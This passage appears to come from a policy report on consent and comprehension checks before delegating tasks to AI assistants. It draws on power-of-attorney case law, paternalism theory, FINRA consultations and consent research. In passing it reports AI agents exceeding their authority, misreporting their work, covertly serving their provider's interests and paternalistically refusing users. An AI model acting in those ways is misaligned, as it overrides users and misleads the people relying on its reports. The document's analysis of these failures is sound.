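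How much she has to understand about the delegate is harder to settle. *Babysitting AI Agents* gives some idea of how much there is to know. The researchers searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 4,367 in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They left out cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task and sorted the rest into 23 kinds of failure, including exceeding its authority, misreporting what it had done, and using up time and money without making progress. They then asked 73 experienced users about these failures. The failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

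Valid consent probably requires very little of this knowledge. People can validly appoint a careless brother to sell their house, but they have to know that he is the person they are appointing. Likewise, if Ana believes that someone at her bank is reading her letters, she hasn't permitted a computer program to read them.

She should also know whose interests the assistant serves. The company behind an assistant can benefit from its work, even if the assistant itself doesn't. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) says that AI agents, unlike human ones, gain no private benefit from what they access for their users, but it also gives the example of an agent that collects training data for its model's provider while working for a user. It counts this as a violation of the relationship between agent and principal. If a company earned commission on the energy supplier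 its assistant chose for Ana and didn't tell her, it would be taking over part of her decision, like the researcher who concealed a known risk.

Other facts about the assistant, such as how often it misreads a bill, affect whether delegating is wise. By Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's reasoning, a person who delegates needs some grounds for expecting the assistant to do well enough. Independent tests or a trial run could provide those grounds without requiring the person to learn how the assistant works, much as people choose a dentist without studying dentistry.

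Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tried something like a trial run with a far more serious decision. In workshops, 15 people aged 40 and over trained an AI proxy on their preferences about resuscitation, then worked through five scenarios with it, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They agreed with the proxy 86.7% of the time. The group was small and well educated, and the decisions were hypothetical. Still, participants could see specific cases in which their delegate would have chosen wrongly for them, which a quiz about the terms wouldn't have shown them.

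### What an English court said a donor must understand

The same puzzle arose in English law with people who were losing the ability to manage their money. Under an enduring power of attorney, one person (the donor) gave another (the attorney, who didn't have to be a lawyer) authority over the donor's property. This authority continued if the donor later became mentally incapable.

In *Re K (Enduring Powers of Attorney), In re F* (1988), the Master of the Court of Protection had refused to register an enduring power of attorney. The donor was capable of understanding the nature of the power when she signed it, but a mental disorder left her unable to manage her property and affairs at the time. The Master's reasoning is somewhat plausible, because it seems odd that someone could delegate what she can't do herself.

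Mr Justice Hoffmann allowed the appeal. He saw "no logical reason" why a person who couldn't exercise her powers shouldn't confer them on someone else. The act's validity depended on whether she understood its nature and effect, not on whether she could have done everything it authorised. In this report's terms, she had to understand the mandate but not the subject. She could also have help, because the test takes account of any explanation the person has received.

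Hoffmann did want more than a vague idea, though. It wouldn't be enough, he said, for a donor to realise only that the document let "Cousin William" look after his property. He accepted counsel's summary of four things the donor should understand:

1. The attorney will be able to take complete authority over the donor's affairs, if the terms provide for this.
2. The attorney will in general be able to do anything with the donor's property that the donor could have done, again if the terms provide for it.
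3. The authority will continue if the donor becomes mentally incapable.
4. If that happens, the donor won't be able to revoke the power unless the court confirms the revocation.

Someone should ordinarily explain these points to the donor, and the evidence should show that she understood them. They concern how large the power is and how she could lose control of it, not investments, mortgages, or even whether Cousin William is honest. The last two points are especially important because the donor has to understand them while she still can.

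An Australian judge put the central point more simply in *Ranclaud v Cabban*, which the law firm Legal Consolidated quotes in *Were you of sound mind when you signed your Power of Attorney?*: the person granting the power must understand "what sort of things the attorney could do without further reference to her". The same test would work almost unchanged for an AI assistant.

Hoffmann's four-point list is still in use. An expert in a Northern Ireland case used it to judge whether someone had been able to grant an enduring power in October 2024 (Judiciary NI, 2026).

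### The certificate for a lasting power of attorney

In England and Wales, people now make lasting powers of attorney instead, under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The donor must have decision-making capacity, meaning the ability, defined in law, to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. (Some disability-rights advocates object to such tests altogether.)

In *Public Guardian v RI* (2022), Mr Justice Poole listed seven things a donor must be able to understand, compared with Hoffmann's four. They include who the attorneys are, which assets they can deal with, how to revoke the power, and the pros and cons of making it or not making it. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2022), which sets out the list, notes that the case doesn't settle whether Hoffmann's rule about donors who can't manage their own affairs carries over to the new powers, but finds the case entirely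 consistent with that rule.

The Act also requires a certificate from a third person. The certifier states that, in their opinion, when the donor signs:

- the donor understands the purpose of the document and the scope of the authority it confers;
- nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to get the donor to sign;
- nothing else would prevent the document from creating a lasting power.

The *Lasting Powers of Attorney, Enduring Powers of Attorney and Public Guardian Regulations* (2007) bar the attorney from being the certifier, along with relatives and business partners of either the donor or the attorney. This precaution is relevant to who should run a comprehension check for AI. The attorney must also sign a separate statement that they understand their duties, including the duty to act in the donor's best interests.

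England and Wales already have, in effect, a compulsory comprehension check for delegation. A lasting power of attorney is valid only if someone certifies that, in their opinion, the person granting it understands it. The check has no set questions or pass mark.

*TA v Public Guardian* (2023), which Wyard (2024) describes in *Court of Protection Property and Affairs Update*, shows how little some certifiers did. In 2021, a 92-year-old woman made two lasting powers of attorney, one for her money and one for her health and welfare, with her daughter as sole attorney. The certifier, who was the daughter's friend and former mother-in-law, spoke to the donor by telephone and later told investigators, "I just asked her if she was happy about it, and she was." The donor's partner was probably in the room.

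Judge McCabe held that this wasn't enough. The Act requires an opinion, and a certifier must take some steps to satisfy themselves that it is reasonable. She couldn't see how the certifier could have formed that opinion without asking the donor the questions the Public Guardian's investigator later raised.

The daughter appealed, arguing that the court could check only whether a certificate existed. Mrs Justice Lieven dismissed the appeal. In passages that Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *LPAs* quotes, she says the court may check that the certifier formed an opinion on all three matters, since otherwise the requirement would be "a nonsense". She adds that a donor might have capacity and still not understand the power because they haven't read it.

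This last point applies to most users of AI assistants, who have the capacity to understand the mandate but haven't read it. Asking them whether they are happy with the terms, as an "I agree" button roughly does, wouldn't have satisfied either judge.

A person could also answer every question about an AI mandate correctly and still be unable to use the answers in deciding. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers make a similar point about powers of attorney. They report that the Ministry of Justice maintains that the certifier's job is to confirm understanding, not to assess capacity, and reply that a donor might understand a power yet be unable to weigh the consequences of making one.

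The *RI* case also shows why a certifier should keep a record. Elliot's *Approach to retrospective determinations of LPA capacity clarified* describes a donor with a learning disability whose mother arranged the power of attorney in 2009. A legal executive interviewed him in private and signed the certificate. Ten years later, after his care home raised concerns about the attorneys, an assessor found that he couldn't understand or retain any information about the power. Because the disability was lifelong, he probably couldn't have done so in 2009 either. By then nobody could find the legal executive, and the court had no account of what the legal executive had asked. It ruled that the donor had lacked capacity to grant the power, which his attorneys had held for over twelve years.

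### Five questions for an AI mandate

Hoffmann's four points convert fairly easily into questions for someone about to delegate to an AI assistant. A fifth question has to cover the assistant itself, because Ana knows much less about a piece of software than she would about Cousin William.

1. What will the assistant do without asking you first?
2. Where does its authority stop, and who has to pay for what it agrees to?
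3. How long will it carry on, and what happens if you fall ill or forget about it?
4. How would you stop it, and what couldn't you undo?
5. Who provides the assistant, what do they gain from it, and how might it let you down without your noticing?

A person who can't answer the first four questions doesn't know how much power they are granting. On the fifth, they need to know whose assistant it is, but a poor answer about how it fails is mainly a reason to explain more or hand over less.

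The questions work better as a conversation than as a tick-box form. The law firm Stone King advises certifiers to ask donors to explain in their own words what a lasting power of attorney is. Concrete cases would probably help too. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, experienced users often didn't remember how agents had failed them until the researchers described specific scenarios. So someone might ask Ana what the assistant would do if a letter arrived demanding £400 for a boiler repair she didn't remember, rather than ask her about "payment permissions".

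Ana could answer aloud. The 2007 regulations let donors have the required information read to them, so a written-only check would be stricter than the law on giving away control of her house. A good answer to the first question might be, "It pays the gas and electric by itself, and it asks me about anything else." She doesn't need to know how the supplier calculates the bill.

The third question is the hardest for Ana, because she has to understand that the assistant will go on paying bills even if she forgets it exists. The certificate for a lasting power of attorney concerns what the donor understands when signing, so the power survives if the donor later forgets it. That is tolerable because the attorney has a legal duty to act in the donor's best interests and a court can cancel the power. An assistant's mandate usually has no such safeguards, so if Ana forgets it, there may be nobody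 to stop it. Her best answer to the fourth question may be the name of a relative who can switch the assistant off.

Ben will find the second question harder than he expects. Tech Policy Press describes how a European digital identity wallet could hold a statement, which a seller could check, that an agent may spend up to €100 on someone's behalf. Ben would need to know whether that limit applied to each purchase or to the whole month. If it applied to each purchase, an agent that made 40 purchases in a day could spend €4,000.

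Ben should also know which of his remarks set limits and which only express wishes. The British government's guide *Make and register your lasting power of attorney* separates instructions, which attorneys must follow, from preferences, which they only have to bear in mind. It advises donors to use "must" in instructions and "prefer" in preferences. If Ben tells his agent that he'd like to buy from local suppliers, he may think he has set a rule when he has only made a suggestion.

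On the fourth question, Ben can stop the agent at any time but can't undo a signed contract. On the fifth, he should realise that he probably won't notice if the agent rejects good job applicants, because he'll never see them. His understanding also can't substitute for the applicants' own. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose consent governs an agent's effects on bystanders, which a comprehension check on Ben doesn't answer.

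### Where the legal model strains

An assistant may change more in a year than a cousin appointed as attorney would, because its developer can update it overnight and make it better at some tasks and worse at others. The government's guide says a donor can't give an attorney power to appoint a replacement, but a big update to an assistant is rather like a replacement chosen by the developer.

Hoffmann's list describes the attorney's authority, not the attorney's ability. If Ana's assistant may pay household bills of up to £200, that permission covers the same things after the assistant is updated. But if Ben has told his agent to do whatever the business needs, each new ability adds to what he has permitted, and his old answers about what he has permitted stop being true. Vague mandates therefore go out of date much faster than precise ones.

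*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* argues against treating consent to agents as static, but warns that asking again about every decision would fail as cookie banners did, because people got used to clicking them away. A sensible compromise would be to repeat a comprehension question only when its correct answer has changed. For example, people would need to answer again if a new version of the assistant could open bank accounts, but not if it only read letters more accurately.

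Assistants can also pass work on. One request can lead to actions by other services and AI agents, each perhaps from a different company with its own interests. The law on attorneys is cautious about passing work on. The government's guide warns that at least one major financial institution won't let attorneys put a donor's money into new schemes where a professional manager makes the investment decisions, unless the document expressly allows it. By the same reasoning, an assistant shouldn't hand Ben's purchasing to another agent unless he has specifically agreed to that, and the first question should cover what the assistant may get others to do. He can't be expected to name every agent involved, but he could know whether his spending limit applies to their combined spending.

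The developer may not know all the risks either. That alone doesn't invalidate consent. Millum and Bromwich's volunteer validly consented to take a drug with unknown risks after being warned that there might be some. An honest developer can give the same warning, and "it might go wrong in ways nobody has found yet" is a good answer to part of the fifth question. But if the developer later discovers a serious fault, it has to tell people, just as a researcher has to tell people about a newly discovered risk.

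A fault may also go unnoticed for a long time. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* points out that a principal sees only the record an agent leaves, which can differ from the agent's true state. Human attorneys can hide things too. Professional Adviser's *Advisers urged to remain 'alert' as LPA financial misconduct complaints rise* (2026) reports that complaints of financial misconduct by attorneys have reached a record of almost 12,000, though these are allegations. The certificate does little to prevent such misconduct, because the certifier examines the donor's understanding and not the attorney's character.

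Even the certifier can be unsuitable. Rose (2026), in *Fraudster turned will writer “should not have certified LPAs”*, reports that the Court of Protection cancelled six lasting powers of attorney (LPAs) because the man who certified them, whom one donor had met on a market stall, had a conviction for fraud.

The law protects people from a bad attorney mainly by putting duties on the attorney and letting a court remove the attorney. An AI assistant can't owe duties in that sense. As Tech Policy Press explains, it also bears no liability, so a principal who suffers a loss has to pursue the company that provides the assistant. Ana could answer all five questions correctly and still have less protection than if she had appointed her cousin.

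## When refusing to act for someone is paternalistic

Suppose Ana's assistant asks her the five questions, she gets two wrong, and it refuses to pay her bills. She says she still wants the help, but the assistant keeps refusing, and its developer says this is for her own good. Philosophers call this paternalism, and many of them think adults have a right to be free of it. But most of them accept one kind of paternalism, which looks a lot like a comprehension check.

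### The unsafe bridge

The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks anyone may grab him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man "does not desire to fall into the river". But if the bridge might hold, Mill thinks only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should then warn him and let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

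The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this into a general theory. He accepted soft paternalism, interfering with a choice only to ensure that it is informed and voluntary, but rejected hard paternalism, overriding an informed and voluntary choice for the chooser's own good. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes the doctrine Feinberg opposed, that preventing harm to the actor himself is "always a good reason" for a criminal prohibition.

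Feinberg also allowed a temporary stop to find out whether a choice is voluntary. An officer who can't tell whether the man has noticed the rotten planks may hold him long enough to ask. If the man says that he has seen them and that his daughter is stuck on the far side, the officer has to let him cross, even if crossing looks foolish.

One of Feinberg's examples is closer to the case of an AI assistant because it involves a request for a service. A patient asks a doctor for a drug that the doctor says will harm him. If the patient replies that it won't, Feinberg thinks his choice is far from fully voluntary, because it rests on a mistake about a medical fact. If he replies that the pleasure is worth the harm, the case is much harder, since he knows what he is choosing.

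Ana could be like either patient. If she believes the assistant can't spend money without asking her, when it can, she is mistaken. If she says it may well pay a bogus bill now and then, but that she prefers that to having her gas cut off, she has weighed the risk and accepted it. Turning her away in the first case protects her from her mistake, but a developer that also does so in the second overrules her decision.

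Mill seems stricter than Feinberg here. A mandate usually carries a risk of harm rather than a certainty of it, and software nearly always has time to give a warning, so Mill would advise warning Ana and then doing as she asks. Adding a question mainly shows whether she understood the warning, which is useful because people readily approve prompts without reading them. A short check is roughly a warning that waits for a reply, and it goes well beyond what Mill recommends only when a bad reply stops the person from delegating.

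### When a check crosses over

A check's pass mark alone can turn it from soft into hard paternalism, by demanding more understanding than consent needs. Imagine ten questions, three about what the mandate permits and seven about its risks, with a pass mark of eight. Ana correctly answers all three questions about the permission and four about the risks, so she fails with seven. Ben correctly answers only one question about the permission but all seven about the risks, so he passes with eight. If Millum and Bromwich are right about consent, Ana has validly consented and Ben hasn't. The developer would be overriding Ana's valid consent for her own sake, while acting on an agreement from Ben that permits very little.

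Feinberg thought that the more dangerous and irreversible a choice is, the more voluntary it must be before others have to leave it alone. Miller and Wertheimer's fair-transaction theory has a similar sliding scale. So a developer could demand more from someone who lets an assistant sell a house than from someone who lets it pay the gas bill, and this would still be soft paternalism. But the risks of that particular choice have to justify the extra demand, and it isn't enough that people would generally be better off knowing more about AI.

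Soft paternalism can sometimes justify more than a temporary delay. Under it, the officer at the bridge may hold the man while finding out whether he knows the planks are rotten, and may keep holding him if he doesn't. Likewise, if Ana still believes after several patient explanations that the assistant only reads her letters aloud, she isn't asking for what she would get. A lasting refusal would then be soft paternalism, although the rights of people with impaired capacity complicate matters.

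Delay becomes hard paternalism when it no longer helps find out whether the person understands. Examples are a 30-day lockout after a wrong answer, or endlessly rewording the same question for someone who has already shown in another way that she understands. The obvious precaution is to limit the number of automated attempts, after which a person talks to her and decides.

Suppose Chloe answers every question correctly on Monday and has to answer the same questions again on Friday, although nothing about the mandate has changed. The developer learns almost nothing from the second test, so on Feinberg's view requiring it is hard paternalism, even though it takes only two minutes. As Malm explains in *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005), Feinberg treated a person's sovereignty over their own life as "all or nothing", so small intrusions are as illegitimate as big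 ones. Friday's test could still be soft paternalism for Ana, whose memory is failing, because the developer might learn that she has forgotten.

Feinberg's absolutism also has strange results when there is a pass mark. If the mark is 80%, the developer may stop someone who scores 79% altogether but may not delay someone who scores 80% even for a moment. Other liberals have had doubts about his position. In *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005), Shafer-Landau writes that Feinberg's case once convinced him but that he is now less sure. If two minutes of questions could protect a person's savings, weighing the delay against the possible loss seems more sensible than ruling the questions out on principle. But each extra question adds little delay, so a cautious developer who weighs them one at a time could keep adding them indefinitely.

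### Choosing not to know

Suppose Ben doesn't want to answer any questions. He says he knows agents make expensive mistakes, could read the list of risks if he liked, and would rather get on with his day. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court accepted that a patient may likewise decide not to hear about the risks of an operation, and that a doctor needn't discuss them with someone who makes this clear. If an assistant refused to work for Ben until he had gone through the list, it would override a decision he had made knowingly. Doing so for his own good would be hard paternalism.

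But Ben can't waive the questions about what he is permitting. He may give a very broad permission, such as "sign whatever the business needs", but he has to realise it is broad. He also needs a rough idea of what he is choosing not to hear. Someone who skips a page because they think it is about cookies hasn't waived the warning it contains about their bank account.

Someone who doesn't pay attention hasn't waived the right to be informed. Billy, the epilepsy patient who stared out of the window while the doctor explained the brain implant, never decided not to listen. If he had said, "I know this could go badly, and I don't want the details", a refusal to operate would have needed a different justification. The duty of care that Millum and Bromwich describe might supply one when the stakes are as high as brain surgery, but refusing on that basis looks rather like hard paternalism, even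 if the profession supports it.

A check could let people waive the explanation by asking, "There are ways this could cost you money that you couldn't get back. Do you want to hear them, or go ahead without?" Nearly everyone might go ahead, turning the check into another click-through notice, and developers would have a commercial reason to make skipping easy. But forcing information on people who have knowingly turned it down isn't obviously better. It might be enough to require people to say briefly, in their own words, what they are skipping.

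People often decline information because they trust somebody. If asked about the assistant's mistakes, Ana might say, "My niece set it up, and she goes through the account with me every Sunday." She would get no marks for this on a test of facts about software, even though the weekly review protects her better than most correct answers would.

Whether such trust is reasonable depends on who receives it. A surgeon has professional duties and can lose their licence. Ana's niece knows her and presumably has nothing to gain from a wrong payment. The company behind an assistant, however, may profit from the arrangement the user has declined to examine. Ana is still free to trust the company, but the company is poorly placed to use her trust as a reason for telling her less.

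### Does anyone have a right to an assistant?

A developer could object that refusing to act for someone can't be paternalistic because it doesn't interfere with them. The officer at Mill's bridge physically stops someone, whereas an assistant that declines to act leaves people with the options they already had. Ana can still pay her own bills, ask a relative or find another product. On this view, a refusal can't violate her rights because she has no right to the company's services.

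The reply conflates two claims, that the refusal violates no right and that it isn't paternalistic. Suppose a man won't lend his brother money for a motorbike because he is sure his brother will get himself killed. He violates no right, since the money is his. But he is still putting his own judgement in place of his brother's on a matter that is his brother's to decide, and his brother can reasonably resent that. The definition of paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy can include such a refusal because it covers omissions as well as acts. So the reply answers the complaint about rights but not the one about disrespect.

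Refusing to act for someone who fails the most basic questions isn't paternalistic, because the assistant is only declining to spend their money without permission. The argument that the assistant has no duty to serve is needed only when the refusal is based on further questions, such as how often the assistant misreads a bill.

How well the reply works there depends heavily on Ana's alternatives. If several assistants offer similar help on different terms, she loses only an afternoon when one refuses. But if she can't afford a bookkeeper, has no family nearby, and can't read the letters herself, she has no one else to turn to and the bills go unpaid. The law has sometimes recognised that a business can owe service to people who depend on it. English common law long required innkeepers and carriers to take anyone who could pay, unless they had a good reason to refuse, because a traveller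 turned away at night might have nowhere else to go. A court might not extend that duty to software, but the moral point applies fairly well. Even so, the company probably owes Ana some usable help, not unlimited standing authority over her account.

The reply fails more completely if every assistant applies the same rule, because Ana then couldn't delegate to any AI until she passed. For her, this would be hard to distinguish from a legal ban. If a law required the rule, it would be a ban, imposed directly on the companies. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, calls this "impure" paternalism because it restricts one group (here, the companies) to protect another (their users). A company that obeys such a law can't defend the check by saying that it is free to choose its customers, since the law has taken that choice away. Every assistant might also apply the rule without a law, if most products ran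 on a few companies' models and those companies adopted the same check. Each company could then truthfully say that it owed Ana nothing, but she would still have no assistant to delegate to.

A comprehension check that people can avoid by switching to another assistant is barely paternalistic, but it also protects very few people, because those who fail will tend to switch to an assistant without a check. Protecting them requires a rule that covers every assistant, and such a rule needs the sort of justification that people demand of legislation.

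### The quarrel over complex investments

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, ran into this objection in 2022. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 22-08* warned of problems when people trade complex products without understanding their features and risks. It asked for comments on whether the existing rules were still suitable, as they dated from a time when most people invested through a professional. Many now trade on apps, without anyone recommending a product or checking that they understand it. People who hand their affairs to an AI assistant are often in a similar position.

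According to SIFMA AMG (2022), a trade group for asset managers, the ideas under discussion would require investors to pass a "knowledge test" before trading complex products. Brokers would also have to reapprove these investors continuously or periodically, even for trades the investors chose themselves.

*Comment Period Closes For FINRA 'Complex' Rule* (2022) counted about 750 published comments by the morning of the last day, with the vast majority opposed. In *Comment On Regulatory Notice 22-08* (2022), Gittes, an individual investor, complained of "nannying investors" and called gateways based on high net worth "classist and discriminatory". Hunt, another individual investor, asked whether investments were now too complex for "regular" people.

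These complaints are about different things. A wealth requirement would keep out a poor investor who understood the product and let in a rich one who didn't, so it doesn't test whether anyone's choice is informed. If its purpose is to protect people who can't afford to lose, it is hard paternalism, and Gittes had reason to resent it. A knowledge test is easier to defend, because an investor who understands the product can pass and go ahead. But Gittes also wrote that everyone should have equal access to all products, which would rule out even Feinberg's temporary stop.

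Professional critics focused on how much the rule might cover. According to Allen, in *Industry Weighs FINRA Proposal to Further Restrict Investor Access to "Complex Products"*, FINRA didn't define a complex product beyond pointing to features that might make it hard for ordinary investors to understand. The commentator Dave Nadig was "a bit terrified" by the possible scope, as ThinkAdvisor's *Edelman, Nadig Say FINRA Complex Product Ideas Are ‘Unworkable,’ Terrifying* (2022) reports. He feared that the term could include target-date funds, which people commonly use to save for retirement. This seems a stronger objection than the one about nannying, because a test for an exotic bet on oil prices leaves people plenty of other ways to invest, while a test for an ordinary retirement fund would make it harder to get something they need. A comprehension check for delegating to AI could spread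 in the same way, from selling a house to booking a dentist.

There was a case for FINRA to act. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, pointed out that FINRA still had significant concerns after nearly 20 years of guidance on complex products. Financial Planning's *FINRA’s potential regulation of ‘complex products’ meets serious blowback from investors* reports that average daily trading in listed options had almost doubled since 2019, from 19.8 million contracts to 38.6 million. More money was at stake, though this doesn't show that the people trading understood less. The 750 comments were also not a fair sample of investors, because people who trade complex products and want to continue have a strong reason to write in, while someone who never understood what they had bought is unlikely to be reading regulatory notices.

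The consultation closed in May 2022 without producing a rule. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, described it as an early step. In ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Treading Carefully on Complex Product Regs* (2022), he said that any proposal would come with an economic analysis and its own comment period. A rule would also have needed the SEC's approval. Cook spoke of balancing investor protection against "preserving investor choice". Regulators routinely strike such a balance, but Feinberg would have refused to do so where investors knew what they were doing.

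### When the danger is to other people

Paternalism means protecting people from themselves, so the objection doesn't apply to a rule that protects someone else. Mill would have let a man cross the unsafe bridge at his own risk, but not drive a bus full of passengers across it. When Ben's agent shortlists job applicants, the applicants bear much of the risk and haven't agreed to it. A developer could therefore refuse Ben for the applicants' sake without treating him as incapable of running his own life.

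However, this justification does not support a comprehension check. An agent that unfairly rejects good candidates will do so even if Ben understands his mandate. He might even pass the check, know exactly what could go wrong, and not care. Limits on the delegation itself would help the applicants, and they would apply whatever Ben understood. For instance, the agent could be allowed to rank candidates only if a person reviews every rejection, or it could be required to keep a record that a rejected candidate can challenge.

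*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published account of how its Claude models should behave, compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break "safety codes that protect others". A client who shows that they understand a fire regulation is still bound by it.

Some tests protect third parties. A driving test protects pedestrians, and a driver who fails it can't demand to drive anyway. But it tests whether someone can drive safely, whereas the five questions test whether someone knows what they have permitted. An equivalent test for Ben would cover employment law and how to spot a biased shortlist. It may be reasonable to require that knowledge of people who hire, but people normally delegate so that they don't have to learn the subject themselves.

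Some harms to others appear only when many people delegate, and gradual disempowerment would be one of them. Even Chloe's excellent understanding would not prevent it, so a society that wanted to prevent it would have to limit what people may delegate.

Real rules often have mixed motives, as the Stanford entry notes, and a developer may sincerely want to protect both Ana and the people her assistant deals with. One way to tell which motive explains the check is to ask whether the developer would keep it for someone whose mandate affected only their own money. If so, the developer has to defend the check against the charge of paternalism in that person's case, and can't do so by citing the need to protect others, such as Ben's job applicants.

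### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The leading developers' published positions on respecting users' choices are closer to Mill's warning than to a compulsory check. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If someone plans a legal but very dangerous activity or a risky personal venture, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then try to fix it that way.

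They are also wary of refusals. In their view, an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, because failing to help usually has a downside even when it is justified. Their list of behaviour to avoid includes being condescending about people's ability to make informed decisions and checking in more than necessary on simple tasks. When Claude does decline, it should do so openly. Even when a business that uses Claude has restricted it, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. This partly answers the objection that Ana has no alternative, provided that help is available elsewhere.

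The closest guidance on whether users can waive explanations concerns a person facing a difficult diagnosis, who may want to talk about it without hearing the odds that a treatment will work. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude gently find out what the person wants to know. They also let users switch off some default cautions. For example, a user who only wants to vent can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, if there are no signs of risk. But these examples are about conversation, and they don't settle how much a user may decline to hear before Claude starts spending their money.

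OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as built around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This value could support either side of the argument about Ana, because asking her questions might strengthen her understanding, but refusing her because of her answers takes away a choice.

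OpenAI is more definite in the passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). It warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". The model may raise overlooked consequences and help the person reflect, for example before they send an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz sums up the position as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots.

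In the new Spec, OpenAI now lets users explicitly override the principle that models should control and communicate side effects. Users can presumably waive disclosure by telling the model not to report the side effects of its work. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he also reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Askell and colleagues admit that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

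A developer could still add a compulsory check to an assistant that followed this guidance, but the developer would need to explain why a warning wasn't enough. Anthropic's guidance already has one firm exception to deference that applies to delegated work. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm in the world, even if someone asks it to. That exception applies regardless of what the person understands, so Chloe couldn't delegate such an action even if she got a perfect score on the check.

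## Whether understanding changes what people hand over

A fair comprehension check may still not help people. To protect Ana's savings, the check has to improve her understanding, and she then has to hand over less or monitor the assistant more closely. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from medical trials and mortgages, where explanations were compulsory long before people had AI assistants.

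### Learning about vaccine trials

Better explanations improve people's understanding. *Randomized, controlled evaluation of a prototype informed consent process* (Coletti, Heagerty and colleagues, 2003) followed 4,892 people at high risk of HIV in eight American metropolitan areas. The study was only a preparation for vaccine trials, so the volunteers weren't deciding whether to take a vaccine. Three months in, the researchers randomly picked a fifth of them to receive a fuller consent process. They asked everyone about ten key facts at the start and then every six months for a year and a half.

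The volunteers knew little at the start. Those who went through the fuller process were more likely than the rest to know each fact, from 1.04 times as likely for one fact to 2.26 times for another. The gains lasted, and they were about as large for people with little schooling as for people with a lot. That is encouraging for Ana, who reads poorly, though it doesn't address her trouble with memory.

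Coletti and colleagues also asked how willing people were to join a vaccine trial, but their abstract reports an effect only on knowledge. An earlier analysis of the same 4,892 people, *Readiness for HIV vaccine trials* (Koblin, Holte and colleagues, 2000), found that willingness fell after the first visit while knowledge rose, and that people who learned more were more likely to become unwilling. The link was strongest among gay men who knew little. At least half of the volunteers stayed willing throughout.

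This looks like what a comprehension check is supposed to do. However, the analysis didn't compare randomly chosen groups, so learning may not be why people changed their minds. Perhaps people who already had doubts paid closer attention to the facts.

What people say about joining a trial also only roughly predicts what they do. Halpern, Metzger and colleagues (2001), in *Who will enroll?*, followed 610 Philadelphia residents at high risk of HIV through 18 months of repeated education sessions. Recruiters later invited 499 of them to join a real vaccine trial. Only 29% of those who had said they were "definitely" willing enrolled, while 8.3% of those who had said "definitely not" did. Participants' knowledge rose over the 18 months but was unrelated to who enrolled.

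A review of many other experiments gives a similar picture. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, looked at 54 ways of improving consent that researchers had tested in randomised trials. Better forms and longer discussions raised understanding on average. Where researchers tracked enrolment in a real study, it stayed the same or went up, with one exception, an experiment in which doctors had to disclose everything to cancer patients. Only three of the 54 used questions with feedback. In one of those, elderly volunteers who had to repeat a quiz after wrong answers, up to three times, scored 89%, compared with 69% for the others. (Some of that gain may have come from practice at the quiz.)

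Understanding can change people's decisions without changing total enrolment. If ten people drop out after learning about the blood tests and ten others join after learning that they can leave at any time, the total stays the same, but twenty people have made a better-informed choice.

Specific facts about a trial may also matter more than general knowledge of how trials work. *Young at risk-people in Maputo City, Mozambique, present a high willingness* cites a Ugandan study in which people became less willing to join HIV vaccine trials after hearing about the trials' features. The deterrents in that study and a Kenyan one included the number and length of the visits, giving blood, and having to delay pregnancy. Like the terms of a mandate, these facts describe what people would be agreeing to. Ben may ignore a warning that AI makes mistakes but reconsider when he learns that his agent can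 sign a two-year lease.

### Three years of quizzes in Botswana

Even if a check teaches Ana something, she has to remember it for as long as the assistant acts for her. *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants* (Chaisson, Kass and colleagues, 2011) followed people's understanding through a three-year trial in Botswana. The trial compared six months with three years of a drug that prevents tuberculosis, and some participants got a placebo for part of the time. To join, people had to answer at least 16 of 20 true-or-false questions correctly. Anyone who failed could talk to a nurse and try once more, but 80% of the participants had passed at the first attempt.

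Partway through, the researchers began repeating the quiz every six months. Nobody had to leave the trial for failing these later quizzes, but nurses went over the material again. Only 63% passed the second quiz, but 72% passed the third and 76% passed the fourth.

The answers to individual questions reveal more than the pass rates. At enrolment, about three-quarters of participants knew that they could withdraw at any time. By the second quiz, the odds of answering that question correctly had fallen by about 40%, though they later recovered. The odds of knowing that the drug could cause nausea fell by about 70% and stayed low, and participants also became less likely to recognise the trial's purpose. But the odds of knowing that they had to give a urine sample at every visit more than tripled. Participants seem to have remembered what they encountered repeatedly at the clinic and forgotten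 the rest.

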